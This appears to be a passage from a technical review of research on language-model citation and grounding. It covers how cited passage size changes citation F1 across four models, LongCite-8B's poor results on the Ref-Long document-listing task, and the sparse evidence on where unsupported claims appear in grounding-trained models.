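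Yang and colleagues' summaries were much shorter than their articles, so running out of material is a less likely explanation for the drop at the end of the summaries. Memory errors and grounding errors can have different causes even when both become more common in longer texts. It would be useful to repeat the topic experiment on small models with sources, keeping the answer length fixed while varying the number of relevant facts in the sources.

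### Citing sentences or longer passages

A claim can be well supported and still carry the wrong citation, and the size of the passages a model cites affects how often this happens. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 585 questions, each with a complete document divided into numbered passages of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Only the numbering changed between these versions of a document.

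In the paper's example, one sentence names a man called Alberic III, and a later one describes his family relationship without repeating his name. When each sentence had its own number, the model cited only the sentence with the name, which didn't support the answer. When one number covered the whole paragraph, the same answer had a sufficient citation.

A judge model scored citation recall and precision, counting a cited passage as correct if it contained anything relevant. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to choose the best passage size for each type of task, then tested that size on the other half.

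| Model | Citation F1, single sentences (%) | Citation F1, chosen passage size (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 59.6 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.0 | 67.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63.1 | 73.2 |

All four models gained 10 to 16 points. Answer correctness hardly changed with passage size, so the gains came mostly from a better match between statements and citations. Summaries of government reports worked best with long passages, while questions that combined separate facts worked best with passages of about four sentences. Deng and colleagues had also found that dividing documents more finely led to worse citations.

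Part of the gain from using paragraphs instead of sentences as passages comes from the scoring. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences and only two are relevant. If each sentence is a separate passage, precision is 2/8, or 25%. If all eight form one passage, precision is 100%, although the cited text is identical. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this leniency but reply that recall, which it doesn't affect, usually fell when passages became very long. That shows that very long passages do harm, but not that the gain from sentences to paragraphs is real.

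To separate passage size from the amount of text cited, Wang and colleagues also compared statements that cited similar numbers of sentences. However, among statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, those with eight-sentence passages cited exactly one passage, while those with single-sentence passages cited about ten. A statement that needs ten citations is probably harder to support than one that needs a single passage, which weakens this comparison.

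Wang and colleagues argue from the same comparison that sentence-level citation holds back larger models most. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the best passage size improved Llama 8B's score by 2% and the 120B model's by 97%. At 32 to 63 sentences, however, the 8B model gained 42% and the 120B model 5%. The smallest and largest models both gained about 10 points in the table above, which doesn't depend on this grouping.

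Passage size can change which model scores higher. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama 8B scored 53.6% with two-sentence passages, ahead of the 70B model (39.8%) and the 120B model (39.3%). With four-sentence passages, the two larger models led by 13 to 15 points. A small model's advantage in citations therefore needs testing at more than one passage size.

When Wang and colleagues labelled 200 statements by hand, they often had to read beyond the citation if the cited passage was one or two sentences long, and had to search for the relevant part if it was 16 or more sentences long. They didn't measure how long the extra reading or searching took. Paragraphs seem the best compromise for readers, particularly if the system can highlight the most relevant sentence.

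### LongCite-8B on a different task

LongCite-8B is a small model fine-tuned to answer questions about long documents and cite individual sentences. *Ref-Long* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this skill carries over to a simpler-looking task, listing which of several numbered documents mention a given item. In one version, the documents are essays with inserted sentences about how many stars a little penguin counted, and the model has to list the essays that contain a particular number.

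The table gives F1 scores for LongCite-8B and for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which the paper names as the model it was built on.

| Task | LongCite-8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in 24 essays, hardest version | 10.2 | 38.9 |
| Statements in 8 news articles | 20.9 | 81.9 |
| Statements in 56 news articles | 7.8 | 30.5 |
| Citations in 8 research papers | 0.4 | 21.5 |

LongCite did much worse than Llama on every task. Wu and colleagues conclude that training for one long-document task may not generalise to another. The scores support this, but they don't show that LongCite lost the ability to find information. In the task with research papers, at least two of the eight papers were correct, so listing all eight would have given an F1 of at least 40%. LongCite's score of 0.4% suggests that it often failed to give a usable list, perhaps because it kept writing answers in the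 format it had learned.

Even so, someone who deploys such a model for a slightly different job would get the same poor result. Training on the task itself worked better. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 500 examples with 8 essays each. On an easier version of the task with 24 essays, its share of exactly correct lists rose from 13% to 45%, but with 8 essays it fell from 59% to 50%.

The test involves no long-form writing, so it doesn't measure how many unsupported claims LongCite would make in an answer. Most directly, it shows that a small model trained to cite needs testing on requests unlike its training examples, as the data-to-text experiments with Qwen3 1.7B also showed.

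### Models trained for grounding

Most of these patterns come from models that were not trained for grounding. Chaganti's results on the amount of text shown come from one 4B model without such training. Wang and colleagues tested passage size on four general models. Zhao and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and gave it no sources. The models in the studies of position had no training for grounding either, and LongWriter was trained to write at length rather than to stay within its sources.

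The evidence from trained models is less specific about where unsupported claims appear. Deng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning improved both grounding and citations, but about 20% of the sentences in the best model's summaries still lacked full support from their citations. The summaries in the dataset were short, at about 4.6 sentences. PIC-LM's low perfect rate on biographies with 50 claims shows that a model trained for grounding still makes errors in long outputs, but He and colleagues didn't report where in the text they occur. In the OpenScholar tests, fine-tuning helped an 8B model keep citing well as the number of passages grew, though adding passages is different from showing more of each one.

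Training could plausibly weaken the effect of a claim's position on whether it is supported. PIC-LM learned from complete answers in which nearly every claim had support, including those at the end, and a list of claims leaves less room for a vague conclusion. Training could also leave the effect unchanged, because it rewarded or penalised whole answers.

Sorting PIC-Bench's claim labels for PIC-LM and the untrained Llama by each claim's position in the 183 long biographies would take little work and would show whether training removed errors evenly or left them concentrated at the end.
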